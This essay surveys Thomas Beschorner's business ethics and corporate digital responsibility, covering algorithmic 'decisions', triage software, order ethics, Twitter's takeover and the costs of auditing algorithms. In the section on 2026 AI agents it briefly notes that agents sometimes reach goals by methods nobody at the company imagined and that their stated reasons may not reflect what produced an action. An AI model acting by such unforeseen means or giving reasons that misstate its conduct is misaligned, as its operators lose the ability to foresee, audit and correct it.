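# Thomas Beschorner on Corporate Digital Responsibility and Companies' Duties Around AI

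## Who Thomas Beschorner is and what corporate digital responsibility means

Thomas Beschorner is professor of business ethics at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland and has been a director of its Institute for Business Ethics since 2011. He studies what companies owe the society in which they do business. Since 2021 part of that work has dealt with algorithms and AI, and in 2023 he published six theses on corporate digital responsibility (CDR). CDR is companies' responsibility for the social and environmental effects of their data, software and AI, and people who use the term usually mean more than obeying the law. People disagree about whether companies will meet this responsibility voluntarily. Beschorner had been developing a theory of business ethics for a decade when he joined that debate.

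He took his doctorate in 2001 at the Max Weber Center in Erfurt, and Weber's sociology still frames that theory. From 2002 to 2007 he led a research group on societal learning and sustainability in Oldenburg, and he held posts at two universities in Montréal before St.Gallen appointed him. The University of St.Gallen's *Thomas Beschorner* profile lists the ethics of digitalization among his main fields and teaching subjects, alongside corporate social responsibility, cultural studies and sport. He co-edits the *Zeitschrift für Wirtschafts- und Unternehmensethik* (zfwu), a business ethics journal in which he has carried on several of his theoretical disputes.

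His institute, IWE-HSG, was founded in 1989 and describes itself as one of the oldest in the field. According to its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2022* (2022), Beschorner runs it with Martin Kolmar and Florian Wettstein, and the three are still guided by "integrative business ethics", the approach of the St. Gallen philosopher Peter Ulrich.

### From CSR to CDR

CDR takes its name from corporate social responsibility (CSR), the older and wider idea that companies are responsible for their effects on society. *Unternehmensverantwortung im digitalen Wandel* (2020), a volume from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, presents CDR as a new approach but acknowledges that it borrows its terminology from CSR. The volume also criticizes public debate on digitalization for dwelling on the risks and neglecting gains such as shared knowledge or a more efficient use of resources.

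Researchers at the IÖW, a German institute for ecological economics, treat CDR as an extension of CSR. In the institute's basic study, *Corporate Digital Responsibility*, Lautermann and Frick (2022) fit digital duties into the fields of responsibility that companies already recognise. They identify six fields of action and address companies in every sector, not only IT. The article *Die Folgen der Digitalisierung für die Unternehmensverantwortung* sets out responsibilities by department: personnel managers answer for the conditions of digital work, production managers for the environmental impact of a networked factory, marketing for customers' data, and purchasing for the raw materials that the digital supply chain consumes.

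Data protection is an awkward item on such a list because European law already requires much of it, so a company can present as CDR what it has to do anyway. A hypothetical online retailer, for example, might score each customer and let only those with a good score pay by invoice. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires the retailer to have a legal basis for using the data, to inform customers, and to let them see and correct the data it holds on them. The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, and equal-treatment law forbids the retailer to turn people away because of their ethnic origin. A retailer that meets these requirements is complying with the law and can claim no special merit for it.

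Now suppose people from poor districts get a lower score even if they have always paid their bills. This may well be legal. The retailer practises CDR if it does more than the law requires, for example by testing for this effect, dropping a profitable variable, explaining refusals in plain language or having an employee review doubtful cases. Its conduct towards warehouse workers or its packaging waste would fall under CSR in the older sense. New laws can turn what is voluntary today into a legal duty within a few years.

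Retailers also have a selfish motive to avoid discriminatory AI. Initiative D21's *Denkimpuls Corporate Digital Responsibility* (2025), a discussion paper from a German digital-policy network, warns that companies using such systems can lose their customers' trust, with serious economic consequences. This motive applies only where customers notice the discrimination, and people rejected because of a score seldom learn why. Beschorner has long distrusted accounts of corporate responsibility that depend on it benefiting the company.

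### Cultural business ethics

His own approach is called cultural business ethics, or *kulturalistische Wirtschaftsethik* in German. Beschorner set out its levels of analysis in *Kulturalistische Wirtschaftsethik* (2013). In *Kulturalistische (Wirtschafts)Ethik* (2021), Beschorner, Hübscher and Kettner turned it into a research programme meant both to explain economic practice and to offer moral orientation. They wanted a "grassroots ethics" that starts in people's everyday surroundings and still leaves room for moral criticism of those surroundings.

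In *Cultural Business Ethics*, a 2025 article in the yearbook *ORDO*, Beschorner uses "culture" to mean the habits, shared ideas and products of human action, including law, within which anyone acts at all. This sense is more basic than the one common among management scholars, who often use the word for a firm's climate, a variable they measure in order to improve performance. For Beschorner, morality is part of culture. It arises where people give each other reasons and ask for them, rather than from philosophers working it out beforehand for managers to apply. In a passage from the research programme that Brink (2021) quotes in *I like*, Beschorner and his co-authors explain that people who become competent in a practice also acquire a stock of reasons. Some of these reasons move people to act and others justify the act afterwards, and they make people answerable for what they do. A credit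 analyst at the retailer, for example, has learned what counts as a good ground for refusing a customer, and can therefore be asked for one.

Beschorner and his co-authors argue that theorists, too, are part of a culture and criticise it from within. This is their answer to the objection that a description of what people accept cannot show what they ought to accept. Beschorner sets three minimal conditions for such criticism. The exchange of reasons must be rational and coherent, it must be inclusive, and it must let people learn morally.

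The 2025 article describes business on five levels. The first is action, where people follow routine, calculate their advantage, or do what they believe is right in itself, a distinction that comes from Weber. The second is the social relations in which they act, of which market exchange is only one kind. The third is institutions, which stabilize those relations as customs, incentives or norms that people regard as legitimate. The fourth is organizations such as companies, and the fifth is the large spheres of society, including the economy, law, politics and science, each with its own logic.

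Beschorner argues that responsibility lies with people and organizations, never with a system, so blaming "the economy" misplaces it. He also rejects the excuse that the market forces companies to maximise profit, and he does so using the theory most favourable to that excuse, the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's systems theory. In Luhmann's theory, the economic system deals only in paying and not paying. But Luhmann also held that organizations deal with several systems at once. A firm has to earn money, obey the law, meet technical standards and face the press. Beschorner calls such organizations "multi-rational" and "poly-lingual", and because a company can handle all these demands, it cannot excuse itself by claiming to understand only prices.

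Beschorner does not infer that companies will behave well, since an organization can appear to meet outside demands while keeping them away from its actual business. Sociologists call this decoupling, and it is commonly known as greenwashing. He also extends responsibility beyond whoever directly caused a harm, using the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's "social connection model". In this model, people share responsibility for an injustice because their actions contribute to the process that produces it, even when nobody can trace a particular victim's harm to a particular act. Their share depends on their power, privileges, interests and collective abilities, though Beschorner thinks these criteria still need a better ethical foundation. The model suits a customer score quite well, since a data broker, a software firm and a payment service may each have contributed to it and can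 each blame the others.

### The quarrel with order ethics

A rival German school, order ethics, holds that morality in a market economy lies chiefly in the rules that all competitors share. Its best-known representative, Karl Homann, had a long dispute with Ulrich in the 1990s. A retailer that alone gives up a profitable variable loses money to rivals that keep it, so moral appeals to single firms achieve little and may leave the decent ones worse off. Order ethics therefore wants legislators to ban the variable for everybody. Companies may then pursue profit within the rules with a good conscience.

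Ingo Pies has developed this line further under the name "ordonomics". He argues that nobody has a duty to act against their vital interests, but that we may expect even a hard-pressed company to work for better rules. Beschorner and Kolmar replied to him in *Locating Ordonomics* (2016). They see the appeal of the argument but object that people have to make, apply and enforce the rules, so even a well-ordered market depends on people who are willing and able to act morally.

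Beschorner and Kolmar also criticize the picture of society as a game. Order ethicists often describe moral problems in business as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by not cooperating but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If a situation really has that form, Beschorner and Kolmar point out, the players cannot get out of it, and any remedy presupposes a larger game around the first. If the larger game is also a prisoner's dilemma, the players still cannot get out. If it contains no conflict, it is hard to see how they got into the dilemma. And if it has several stable outcomes, game theory has no convincing account of how a society moves from a bad one to a better one. Pies hopes to show that both sides can gain in many apparent conflicts of values. Beschorner and Kolmar answer that the serious ethical problems begin where one side's gain is the other's loss.

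Beschorner does not oppose regulation. In the same reply, he and Kolmar agree that it is often more efficient for a society to assign a responsibility to institutions than to leave it to each person's conscience. The *ORDO* article keeps the legal framework as part of the theory and objects only to the strict division between a state that sets the rules and companies that act within them. Companies lobby, help develop voluntary standards such as ISO 26000, and often determine what complying with a law means in practice by how they respond to it. I would call this the strongest point against order ethics, but it also supports a harder conclusion than Beschorner draws from it in the article, which is that companies that help shape the rules can also weaken them.

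He is equally critical of those who trust in character. German chambers of commerce like to invoke the "honourable merchant", a figure from the Hanseatic League and the Italian Renaissance. In 2016, in *Wertlos* ("worthless"), Beschorner dismissed this ideal as having no moral content, since honour is at best a reward for good conduct and gives no guidance on what good conduct is. He noted that companies had used more such terms since the financial crisis, when a well-chosen signal promised a better reputation. Still, he accepted that a public ideal can be useful if it promises more than companies currently deliver, because they then have a promise to fulfil.

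Alexander Brink, a business ethicist in Bayreuth who had defended the honourable merchant, demanded that cultural business ethics itself supply content. In his reply to the 2021 programme, he asked what its proponents would tell a parliamentary hearing or a car maker's board about sustainability or digitalization. They had described their theory as an abstract heuristic that practical tools could later make concrete, which Brink thought would not be enough in the longer run. He also suspected that a concept of culture wide enough to cover every practice explains none of them. The first complaint has force, because Beschorner's three conditions do not settle whether the retailer may count a postcode in its score. They do tell the retailer how to arrive at the score and defend it, and a scoring rule on which no refused customer ever had a say would fail the test of inclusion. Beschorner's six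 theses on CDR followed two years later.

### What he has written on AI, and where

Beschorner writes often for newspapers and magazines, though seldom about AI. The list of public contributions that his institute, IWE-HSG, keeps for the years 2022 to 2024 gives this picture:

| Year | Subject | Outlet | AI or digital products? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Twitter (two essays, one with Guido Palazzo) | none listed | Yes, a platform company |
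| 2022 | Climate activism; the World Cup; a windfall tax | none listed | No |
| 2023 | Six theses on CDR | Forum Wirtschaftsethik | Yes |
| 2023 | The EU's AI Act | CSR Magazin | Yes |
| 2023 | Science and society | NZZ | No |
| 2023 | Lessons of the pandemic (with Döring and Dabrock) | FAZ | No |
| 2023 | Companies' sustainability concepts (with Scholz) | Handelsblatt | No |
| 2023 | The climate debate; staging in politics | Zeit Online | No |
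| 2024 | Companies as political actors (with Scholz) | FAZ | No |
| 2024 | Business and the far right (one with Scholz) | Handelsblatt, Zeit Online | No |
| 2024 | Companies for democracy, a booklet and chart (with Taubken) | none listed | No |

Both texts on digital responsibility and AI law appeared in specialist magazines for readers in business ethics and CSR. The pieces in the large newspapers cover climate, the pandemic, science and, by 2024, the far-right party AfD and the political role of companies.

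The *Thomas Beschorner* entry in the University of St.Gallen's research repository lists 297 publications. They include a November 2021 article on data-driven medicine, written with Dirk Helbing and others, and an article on freedom in the digital world in the journal *Morals & Machines*. His earlier paper in the same journal, from December 2021, is about whether algorithms make decisions at all.

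## Who answers for an algorithm's result, up to 2022

Beschorner's 2021 texts on AI deal largely with the word "decide". In *Algorithmen entscheiden nichts* ("algorithms decide nothing"), an August essay for the German magazine *Philosophie Magazin*, Beschorner and Krause (2021) objected to saying that algorithms "decide" or that cars drive "autonomously". They argued that AI lacks imagination, justifications and ideas of the good life, which only humans have. *Algorithms, Decision-making, and the Human Outside the Code*, a jointly written paper published that December in the second issue of *Morals & Machines* (2021), made a similar case to academic readers.

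The choice of verb has practical consequences for companies because whoever decides can normally expect to answer for the decision. Saying that the software turned a customer down leaves out the retailer that bought it, set it up and profits from it.

### Why a calculation is not a decision

The abstract in the University of St.Gallen's repository gives the argument in four steps:

1. An algorithm calculates. It turns data into a score, a ranking or a prediction.
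2. People may treat this result as an important basis for a decision, and it may really be one.
3. A decision also contains, at least implicitly, ideas about the future with a "fictional surplus", and a process of justification.
4. A calculation has neither, so it is not a decision, and it is misleading and "problematic" to call it one.

"Fictional surplus" most plausibly means whatever a person adds to the evidence when deciding. This reading draws on *Uncertain Futures*, a 2018 volume the paper cites, edited by Jens Beckert and Richard Bronk, on imaginaries, narratives and calculation in the economy. Imaginaries, in this sense, are pictures of the future that people act on even though nobody can work out that future in advance. A manager who opens a factory has sales forecasts, but also a picture of the town, the workforce and the firm in ten years' time that no amount of data contains.

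Justification is easier to connect to Beschorner's other work, because it is also central to his cultural business ethics. On this view, to decide is to take a position that others can question.

The argument depends heavily on the words "at least implicitly". Most people decide many things out of habit, and a tired doctor may act without imagining the future or going over reasons. If an implicit justification is enough for the doctor, it is not obvious why the criteria a programmer has built into software should not count as one too. The best answer is probably that someone can ask the doctor for reasons the next day, and the doctor will have to reply. But then whether something counts as a decision depends much more on what happens between people afterwards than on what went on in the doctor's head.

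The paper closes with an "invitation to reflect" on the role of humans outside the code, and not merely "in the loop". A human in the loop checks what an automated process proposes and confirms or overrides it. By then, other people have already chosen what the software predicts, which data it uses and how it presents the result. The checker has little say over these choices but may still get the blame. The paper's reference list includes Madeleine Elish's work on "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame when a system they barely control goes wrong, and a study of automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion.

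In *Digital Freedom*, written for the magazine *Philosophy Now*, Fischli and Beschorner (2022) use the phrase "outside the code" for people who can still ask which areas of life society should keep free of AI for reasons of principle. Their examples are AI-supported weapons, surveillance by facial recognition, and algorithms that make triage decisions in intensive care. So the phrase covers the public, which can refuse a system altogether, as well as the people who build and run it. Because this group is so broad, a company could easily avoid responsibility unless someone works out who must answer for what.

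### A constructed example: one bed, two patients

In an invented example, a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it. Software estimates that patient A has a 62 percent chance of surviving if given the bed and patient B a 58 percent chance.

If the estimates are accurate, both patients would certainly die without the bed, and the hospital wants only to save as many lives as possible, it should give the bed to the patient with the higher score. Over a hundred such pairs, always choosing the higher score would save about four more people than always choosing the lower. But each of these conditions can fail. An error of a few points in either estimate could reverse the order. The scores also leave out each patient's chance of surviving without the bed. Suppose A would have a 30 percent chance on the ordinary ward and B only 10 percent. The expected number of survivors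 is then 0.62 + 0.10 = 0.72 if A gets the bed and 0.58 + 0.30 = 0.88 if B does, because B gains more from treatment despite having the lower score.

The *Israeli Position Paper* on triage, which a joint commission wrote during the pandemic in 2020, calls for comparing each patient's expected benefit from intensive care with the expected outcome without it. If patients are still tied, the commission uses medical considerations and first come, first served. No survival estimate implies that arriving first should count. A lottery would also break the tie, and some people would find it fairer to a patient who lives far from the hospital.

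Better software could supply the missing probabilities. It could not settle whether a lead of four points is a real difference or a tie, whether the hospital should count lives or years of life, or whether an earlier illness that lowers B's score may also cost B the bed. These questions have different addressees:

| What still needs a reason | Who owes the answer |
|---|---|
| Following the score in this case | The physician on duty |
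| Treating four points as a difference, or as a tie | Senior physicians and the ethics committee |
| Predicting survival to discharge and not survival after a year | The firm's developers, and the hospital staff who ordered the software |
| Selling it with or without tests on disabled patients | The firm's management |
| Showing two exact figures and no margin of error | The firm's product designers |
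| Using such software for triage at all | The hospital's board and, behind it, legislators |

The physician on duty is the only person in the table who is "in the loop", but asking only that physician would miss most of what led to the result.

*Ethical aspects of triage in civil and military contexts*, an interview study with physicians, points out that patient A never competes only with patient B, because doctors always have to consider everyone who needs intensive care, which can include patients already in a bed. Taking a bed from one patient to give it to another with better prospects is called ex post triage, and Germany banned it in 2022. On 23 September 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court declared the whole federal triage provision void because the federal government had no power to make it. The court did not rule that ex post triage was permitted or required, and it generally left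 any legislation to the German states. The ruling did not affect any patient's chance of survival, but it changed the grounds on which a German hospital could defend its choice.

### "Triage 4.0"

Helbing and Seele, who later co-wrote with Beschorner, had already discussed such cases in *Ethisch sterben lassen* ("letting people die ethically"), a guest commentary on the ethics of digitalization. They finished it before the pandemic, and the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* (NZZ) printed it in March 2020. Helbing and Seele (2020) observe that what religion calls the inscrutable ways of the Lord, and insurance law calls force majeure, creates a "relieving" justice of chance. In the bed example, a coin toss would bring that relief. But once the hospital has scores of 62 and 58, ignoring them is also a choice that somebody has to defend.

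A year and a half later, the physicist and social scientist Dirk Helbing returned to the subject in *Triage 4.0* (2021), written with Beschorner, Bruno Frey, Andreas Diekmann, Thilo Hagendorff, Peter Seele, Sarah Spiekermann-Hoff, Jeroen van den Hoven and Andrej Zwitter. They accept that health data and machine learning can support accurate diagnoses, better treatments and lower costs, but they worry about side effects, including discrimination, the "mechanisation of death", and the selection of people by genetic, social, behavioural or technological criteria. They warn that such selection may have eugenic effects or amount to social Darwinism.

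Discrimination is the easiest of these to trace. If a hospital treated a group of patients badly in the past, more of them died. Software that learns from the hospital's records will predict lower survival for that group, and a hospital that allocates beds by this prediction will treat the group badly again, even if no programmer intended it.

Helbing and colleagues add that many unintended effects become visible only after years, and that society lacks the criteria, experience and methods to rule out things going terribly wrong. They conclude that handing decision-making, responsibility or control to machines could be dangerous and irresponsible, and would seriously conflict with human rights and the constitution.

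The warning about eugenics describes what might happen. There is also evidence that refusing to rank patients leads to more deaths. A 2023 study, *Simulation of the mortality after different ex ante (secondary) and ex post (tertiary) triage methods*, compared rules for allocating intensive-care beds. In the simulation, repeated ex post triage by survival probability lowered deaths in every group of patients considered, including people with disabilities. The German ban, meant to protect disabled people, produced significantly more deaths among them than among the non-disabled. A real hospital has to estimate the survival probabilities that the simulation takes as given, and the study stresses the need for a proper data basis, so the worry about biased records remains. But *Triage 4.0* cannot base its case on the number of deaths alone. Its stronger argument is that a patient may lose a bed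 for a reason that nobody in the hospital knows or is prepared to defend, which would be objectionable even if the software saved more people overall.

It also puts *Triage 4.0* somewhat at odds with the paper on decisions. *Triage 4.0* warns against handing decision-making to machines, which assumes that machines could take it over. If a calculation is never a decision, a hospital that tries to hand its decision over is still making it and has only stopped paying attention to that. This description is harsher on the hospital than the one in *Triage 4.0*, and it fits Beschorner's view of responsibility better.

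### Freedom as more than being left alone

A patient who gets no bed or a customer who gets no credit has not been interfered with in the ordinary sense, as they would be if someone locked them up or read their letters. If freedom is the absence of interference, it is hard to say what has gone wrong. *Digital Freedom* (2022), also in *Morals & Machines*, finds that this account of freedom dominates writing on digital technology. The paper does not reject it, since liberal societies have good reason to fear surveillance, but argues that debate about technology has more to gain from positive and social ideas of freedom.

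The journal paper draws on two philosophers for three considerations that non-interference leaves out: collective self-determination, capabilities and mutual recognition. John Christman has defended positive freedom, which concerns people's capacity to govern their own lives. Axel Honneth's idea is social freedom, which Fischli and Beschorner explain in their magazine essay. They write that nobody is an isolated "I", that other people help to make us who we are, and that we become free in our relations with them, not in spite of them.

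Three demands follow: new forms of political participation that give people power over digital technology, more diversity and collective awareness in the digital industry, and "progressive" political regulation meant to release the technology's social potential as well as prevent harm.

In the magazine essay, the reason for demanding diversity is that software developers are mainly well-educated white men, and they determine in code which characteristics of a person are relevant. Fischli and Beschorner think this can systematically disadvantage everybody else. The argument has some merit, but it probably overestimates the developers' influence. In the bed example, the hospital's buyers choose the outcome to predict and the bias comes from old patient records, so a more diverse team of programmers would still work with the same target and the same biased data. Participation seems the more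 useful demand because it would involve patients and disabled people before the hospital signs a contract.

According to the essay, users also need digital competence, meaning an understanding of the effects of what they do online. Social media users, for instance, should not comment on an article after reading only the headline. This advice is sensible but fits a little awkwardly with the rest of the essay, because digital competence does not help people contest a score they have never seen. Fischli and Beschorner are increasingly sceptical of companies' self-control and put more hope in regulation and a stronger civil society to bring about change. They want non-governmental organisations to have the resources to put some of their criticisms into practice.

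### AI agents that give reasons

All of this dates from a time when "algorithm" mostly meant software that displayed a score. By 2026 companies use AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. Such an agent can describe several possible futures in detail and give reasons when asked, often good ones. This makes it harder to defend the claim in *Philosophie Magazin* that only humans have imagination and justifications. If a decision required only imagining a future and giving reasons, an agent that refuses a refund and explains why would have made one.

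The possibility that an agent's stated reasons didn't produce its action matters a good deal to anyone who has to audit the agent. It gives Beschorner only a limited defence, though, because he and his co-authors accept in their research programme that people, too, have reasons that only justify an act afterwards.

A better defence is based on the consequences of giving reasons. When a hospital justifies refusing a patient a bed, the relatives can reject the justification, complain and go to court. The hospital may then have to pay compensation or change its rule. An agent can write a moving apology, but it cannot pay damages or lose an operating licence, as the company that runs it can. This version of the argument still holds for the agents of 2026, but it has to give up the claim about what machines are unable to do. It is now about who owes other people an answer, and it relies much less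 on imagined futures and the fictional surplus.

Daniel Stader argues in *Algorithms Don't Have A Future* (2024) that calculation cannot replace human judgement, because human judgement gives computational structures their context, meaning and purpose. Critics of AI have traditionally opposed the two and feared such a replacement. An agent that handles refunds has a goal, a spending limit and access to certain accounts because people at the company judged these appropriate. When nobody is involved at each step, those earlier judgements are most of what the company has left to answer for, so the human outside the code matters more with agents than with the software of 2021.

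AI agents create one new difficulty because they sometimes reach a goal in a way that nobody at the company imagined. If a decision requires imagining a future, then nobody decided on that method, and a company might use this as a defense. The reply has to be that the company decided to let the agent choose its own methods and could foresee surprises, even if not this particular one.

### The objection from delegation

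A simpler objection applies however clever the software is. Organizations delegate decisions all the time. A bank may have software approve every loan below a certain amount, and both the bank and the applicant treat the resulting letter as the bank's decision. European data protection law also refers to decisions based solely on automated processing. If deciding means selecting one option with binding effect, the software decides, and Beschorner has merely reserved the word for people.

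The philosopher Susanne Hahn has raised the same question about medicine. According to CAIS's *Algorithmic “decisions” in medicine* (2023), an announcement of a lecture in Berlin, Hahn asked what misleading associations the word "decision" carries over from human action, and which understanding of it fits the sorting that algorithms do. She thereby allows that there may be several legitimate understandings, which seems right, since it would be pointless to forbid lawyers from using the word in their own sense.

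The best reply available to the 2021 paper rests on what the bank has delegated. Before the first application arrived, someone at the bank chose a cutoff score for approving loans. That person expected a certain number of loans and defaults, and could give reasons for the cutoff. The software then applies the decision thousands of times. If the bank delegated to a human loan officer instead, it would gain a second person who could explain a refusal, doubt the rule and bear some of the blame. Software adds no such person, so all the responsibility stays with the people who set the cutoff and those who keep it in force.

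This reply answers the objection, but it also shows how weak the bank's justification is. Whoever set the cutoff had reasons for the policy but none for refusing this particular applicant, whom no one at the bank has considered. If justification is part of deciding, the bank needs an employee whom the applicant can reach, who understands the case and who has the power to change the result. That is expensive for a lender with a million applications a year, and a rival without such employees can offer cheaper loans.

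## Company self-commitments and their limits, 2022 to 2023

A company's self-commitment lasts only as long as the people in charge want it to. For example, a lender that has people review its refusals, though the law doesn't require it, can drop the practice the next year. In the autumn of 2022, Twitter's new owner quickly set a self-commitment aside.

### A public forum with one owner

Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022 for $44 billion. The service had some 200 million users, including politicians and journalists, and had lost money in most of the previous ten years. Musk said he was investing in the world's digital town square. Social Europe's *Killing Twitter* (2022) objected that a town square consists of its people, not its pavement, and that Musk had bought only the pavement.

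Beschorner wrote two essays on the takeover that year, and the University of St. Gallen lists both among his institute's public contributions. One is *Musk macht Twitter vom Gasthaus zum Wirtshaus*. "Gasthaus" and "Wirtshaus" both mean "inn", but the first comes from the German word for guest and the second from the word for landlord. He wrote the other, *Twitter-Management: Der vermurkste Kapitalismus* ("botched capitalism"), with the Lausanne business ethicist Guido Palazzo.

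The day after the purchase, Musk announced on Twitter that a council with widely diverse viewpoints would deal with content moderation, and that he would not reinstate any accounts before it met. Three weeks later he reinstated Donald Trump's account, though no council had met. He had instead polled Twitter's users, and 51.8 percent of about 15 million votes were in favour.

A poll lets users take part, but it does not meet the conditions for moral criticism in Beschorner's cultural business ethics, which include inclusion and a rational exchange of reasons. Voters gave no reasons, people outside Twitter had no vote, and Musk alone chose the question and decided whether to respect the result. Nobody could hold him to his promise of a council either, because he had made it to the public in general and owned the company that was supposed to keep it.

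### What Beschorner and Scholz call a sham

On 20 June 2023 Beschorner published six theses on CDR and sustainable digitalization in *Forum Wirtschaftsethik*. That September he and Markus Scholz wrote an essay for the business newspaper *Handelsblatt* on what companies make of sustainability. The essay, reprinted in IWE-HSG's *Jahresbericht 2023*, is about sustainability and corporate values in general and does not discuss AI. Its criteria still fit promises about software quite well, because companies use much the same vocabulary for them.

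Beschorner and Scholz begin with the terms corporate responsibility, corporate citizenship, creating shared value, ESG (environmental, social and governance criteria) and the "triple bottom line" of economic, ecological and social results. All seem to promise more than profit for shareholders. Beschorner and Scholz call most of these concepts a *Mogelpackung*, German for a package that looks fuller than it is, because when in doubt companies use them to pursue economic value alone.

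Their explanation is based on how business uses the word "value". Most people value friendship and democracy without asking what they earn from them. Business has narrowed the word to what can be expressed in money on a balance sheet. Companies then treat human rights, diversity or the protection of nature as means to an end, counting them only as indicators in an economic calculation. Beschorner and Scholz mock this as business-case thinking in a "win-win wonderland".

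They also trace how some of the terms lost their meaning. Responsibility implies a dialogue, since both the German and English words carry the idea of answering. Corporate citizenship once described companies as citizens in the republican sense, who work for the common good, but many German-speaking managers now take it to mean donations. Sustainability concerns justice within and between generations, but companies have reinterpreted it as long-term economic success, or as a balance of ecological, social and economic concerns in which the economic ones take priority.

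Beschorner and Scholz accept that a company can save money by using fewer resources, or attract staff and investors by behaving well, and they say that moral conduct does not have to hurt to be moral. TU Dresden's *Gastbeitrag von Thomas Beschorner und Markus Scholz im Handelsblatt* (2023), a short notice, also stresses that economic, social and ecological perspectives need not exclude one another. Beschorner and Scholz object to a company that thinks only in economic terms and so never has to face a conflict between values.

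It is therefore hard to tell from outside whether a company has made a commitment only for show. Suppose two retailers both stop using postcodes in their customer scores, one because its managers find the practice unfair and the other because a newspaper has criticised it. As long as the newspaper keeps watching, they behave identically. They behave differently only when using postcodes would be profitable again and nobody is looking. A self-commitment that has never cost a company anything is therefore weak evidence of its motives, even if the commitment has done some good.

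The essay is less helpful on how much a company should give up when values conflict. Beschorner and Scholz write that human rights should carry no price tag, which is clear enough for forced labour. Software testing is different, because spending more nearly always uncovers more errors. A retailer that spends €2 million on audits but declines to spend €4 million has limited what it will pay for fairness, and it can hardly avoid doing so. It can still explain that limit to the people the remaining errors will affect, which is closer to what Beschorner and Scholz mean by responsibility than spending any particular sum.

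### Responsibility as a competitive advantage

Alexander Brink, who had criticised cultural business ethics for lacking content, has worked on the practical side of CDR. He and Frank Esselmann, a partner at the Bayreuth university spin-off concern GmbH, advised the companies that drew up a German CDR code with the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection. Wißler recounts in *Interview mit Alexander Brink und Frank Esselmann* that the ministry and the companies published the code in June 2021.

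In a survey that Brink, Esselmann and two colleagues published in 2020, companies saw a need to act on digital responsibility, and competition for consumers' trust strengthened that need. They moved fastest on data privacy, where they faced pressure from both the market and legislators. On the whole they thought more about opportunities than risks, and they hoped that showing outsiders they were responsible would improve their competitive position.

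Beschorner and Scholz would not object to that hope as long as it is not the only reason. The prospect of loyal customers may well persuade managers with no interest in ethics to fund a project. In *Corporate Digital Responsibility*, a collected volume that also prints the German code, Michael Söllner writes about how companies can combine diversity and profit. For Beschorner and Scholz, diversity is also a matter of respect and dignity, so a company would still owe it to people even when it did not help profits.

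The word "visible" is the weak point. A company looking for a competitive advantage will tend to build a privacy dashboard, which every customer can see, before a test that stops reliable people in poor districts from being refused because of their scores, which almost nobody can see. Customers also do not reliably punish companies that take too much data. Initiative D21 describes them as often facing a difficult choice between protecting their privacy and giving up more data for better digital services. Many will take the better service.

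Another weakness of a code of general principles is that a company can keep its word in several incompatible ways. Suppose a retailer promises fair credit decisions and receives 1,000 applications from each of two districts. In the richer district 900 applicants would pay their bills, and in the poorer one 700 would. If the software predicted this perfectly, the retailer could approve everyone who would pay and no one else, but its approval rates would be 90 and 70 percent. If it wanted equal rates of 80 percent, it would have to refuse 100 reliable people in the richer district and accept 100 who would not pay in the poorer one. Both policies can be defended as fair. Unless the retailer has said in advance which one it means, it can wait for the results and report whichever figure looks better.

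### One company pays 2 percent, its rivals nothing

Order ethicists object that a company which does more than the law requires loses out to rivals that do not. The seriousness of this objection depends on how much the company loses.

A hypothetical online retailer sells a million orders a year at €100 each. Each order costs it €80 in goods and delivery, and its fixed costs are €15 million, so its profit is €5 million. It then decides to spend 2 percent of its revenue on auditing its algorithms.

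| Situation | Price | Orders | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody audits | €100 | 1,000,000 | €5.0m |
| Only this retailer audits and keeps its price | €100 | 1,000,000 | €3.0m |
| Only this retailer audits, raises its price and loses 6 percent of orders | €102.04 | 940,000 | €3.8m |
| Only this retailer audits and gains 11.1 percent more orders | €100 | 1,111,111 | €5.0m |
| All retailers audit, all raise prices and nobody loses orders | €102.04 | 1,000,000 | €5.0m |

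The audits cost 2 percent of this retailer's revenue, which equals 40 percent of its profit. Raising the price recovers some of the money but drives some customers away. If rivals with the same costs pick up the 60,000 lost orders, they earn an extra €1.2 million without doing anything. To recover the cost through customer trust alone, the retailer would need about 11 percent more orders, which is a lot to expect from audits few customers will notice.

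Avoiding a scandal is a better business case. If the audits remove a 5 percent yearly risk of a scandal that would cost €40 million, they save €2 million a year on average and break even. But a manager who skips them and leaves after three years has about an 86 percent chance of seeing no scandal. The manager may well benefit from skipping audits that would benefit the company in the long run.

Even so, the retailer can afford the audits, because it still earns €3 million. Beschorner rejects the excuse that the market forces companies to maximise profit, and he is right in this case, because the retailer can survive with less. If its profit had been €1.5 million before the audits, they would have left it with a loss of €0.5 million. Ingo Pies's point that nobody has a duty to act against their vital interests would then apply, at least if the loss continued. Order ethicists and Beschorner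 could agree on both cases and disagree only about how many companies are in the second position.

The burden also depends on company size, because testing a scoring system costs roughly the same whether it scores one million customers or ten million. A retailer with ten times the revenue might pay the same €2 million, or 0.2 percent of revenue. The objection is therefore much stronger for small companies than for the large ones that tend to make it. An expensive standard can even give large companies an advantage over smaller competitors.

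Proponents of order ethics prefer the solution in the last row of the table, which companies could in principle reach through a joint self-commitment, without any law. But each company could then save €2 million by quietly cutting its audits while the others kept theirs. The agreement holds only if someone outside the companies can check what they do.

### What outsiders can check

IÖW's *Building an alliance for CDR*, a discussion paper that followed its 2022 study, describes CDR as still in its infancy, hardly widespread in the German economy and often understood too narrowly. It makes five recommendations for starting an alliance of companies and other groups. The 2022 study does not establish whether companies that adopt CDR treat people better.

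The most detailed evidence on that question from Beschorner's institute concerns Swiss commodity trading, an industry with about 550 companies and 35,000 employees. Isabel Ebert, Henrietta Dorfmüller, Rose Wangui Kimotho, Pascal Dey and Florian Wettstein analysed 6,286 media reports from 1993 to 2021 and interviewed 48 people from trading companies, associations, NGOs, politics, banks, journalism and research. IWE-HSG printed their findings in the same annual report as the *Handelsblatt* essay.

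Critical coverage increased sharply, especially from 2010 on. Traders who had been indifferent to or unaware of the harm their business caused became more aware of it, and the companies introduced guidelines and procedures at their headquarters. Ebert and colleagues could not establish how much these steps protected people and the environment, because the companies kept information confidential and the researchers had limited access in the field. They found it hard to tell leading practice from window dressing, partly because there were few reliable measures and companies reported in ways that could not be compared.

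They also found that companies responded to whoever could put pressure on them. Oil traders said sanctions and banks influenced them most, while gold traders followed the Swiss financial regulator and a London trade association. Traders in farm products felt pressure from customers and were more willing to work with competitors, for instance by exchanging good practices. Some traders dismissed the banks' compliance checks as ineffective, while others took them seriously.

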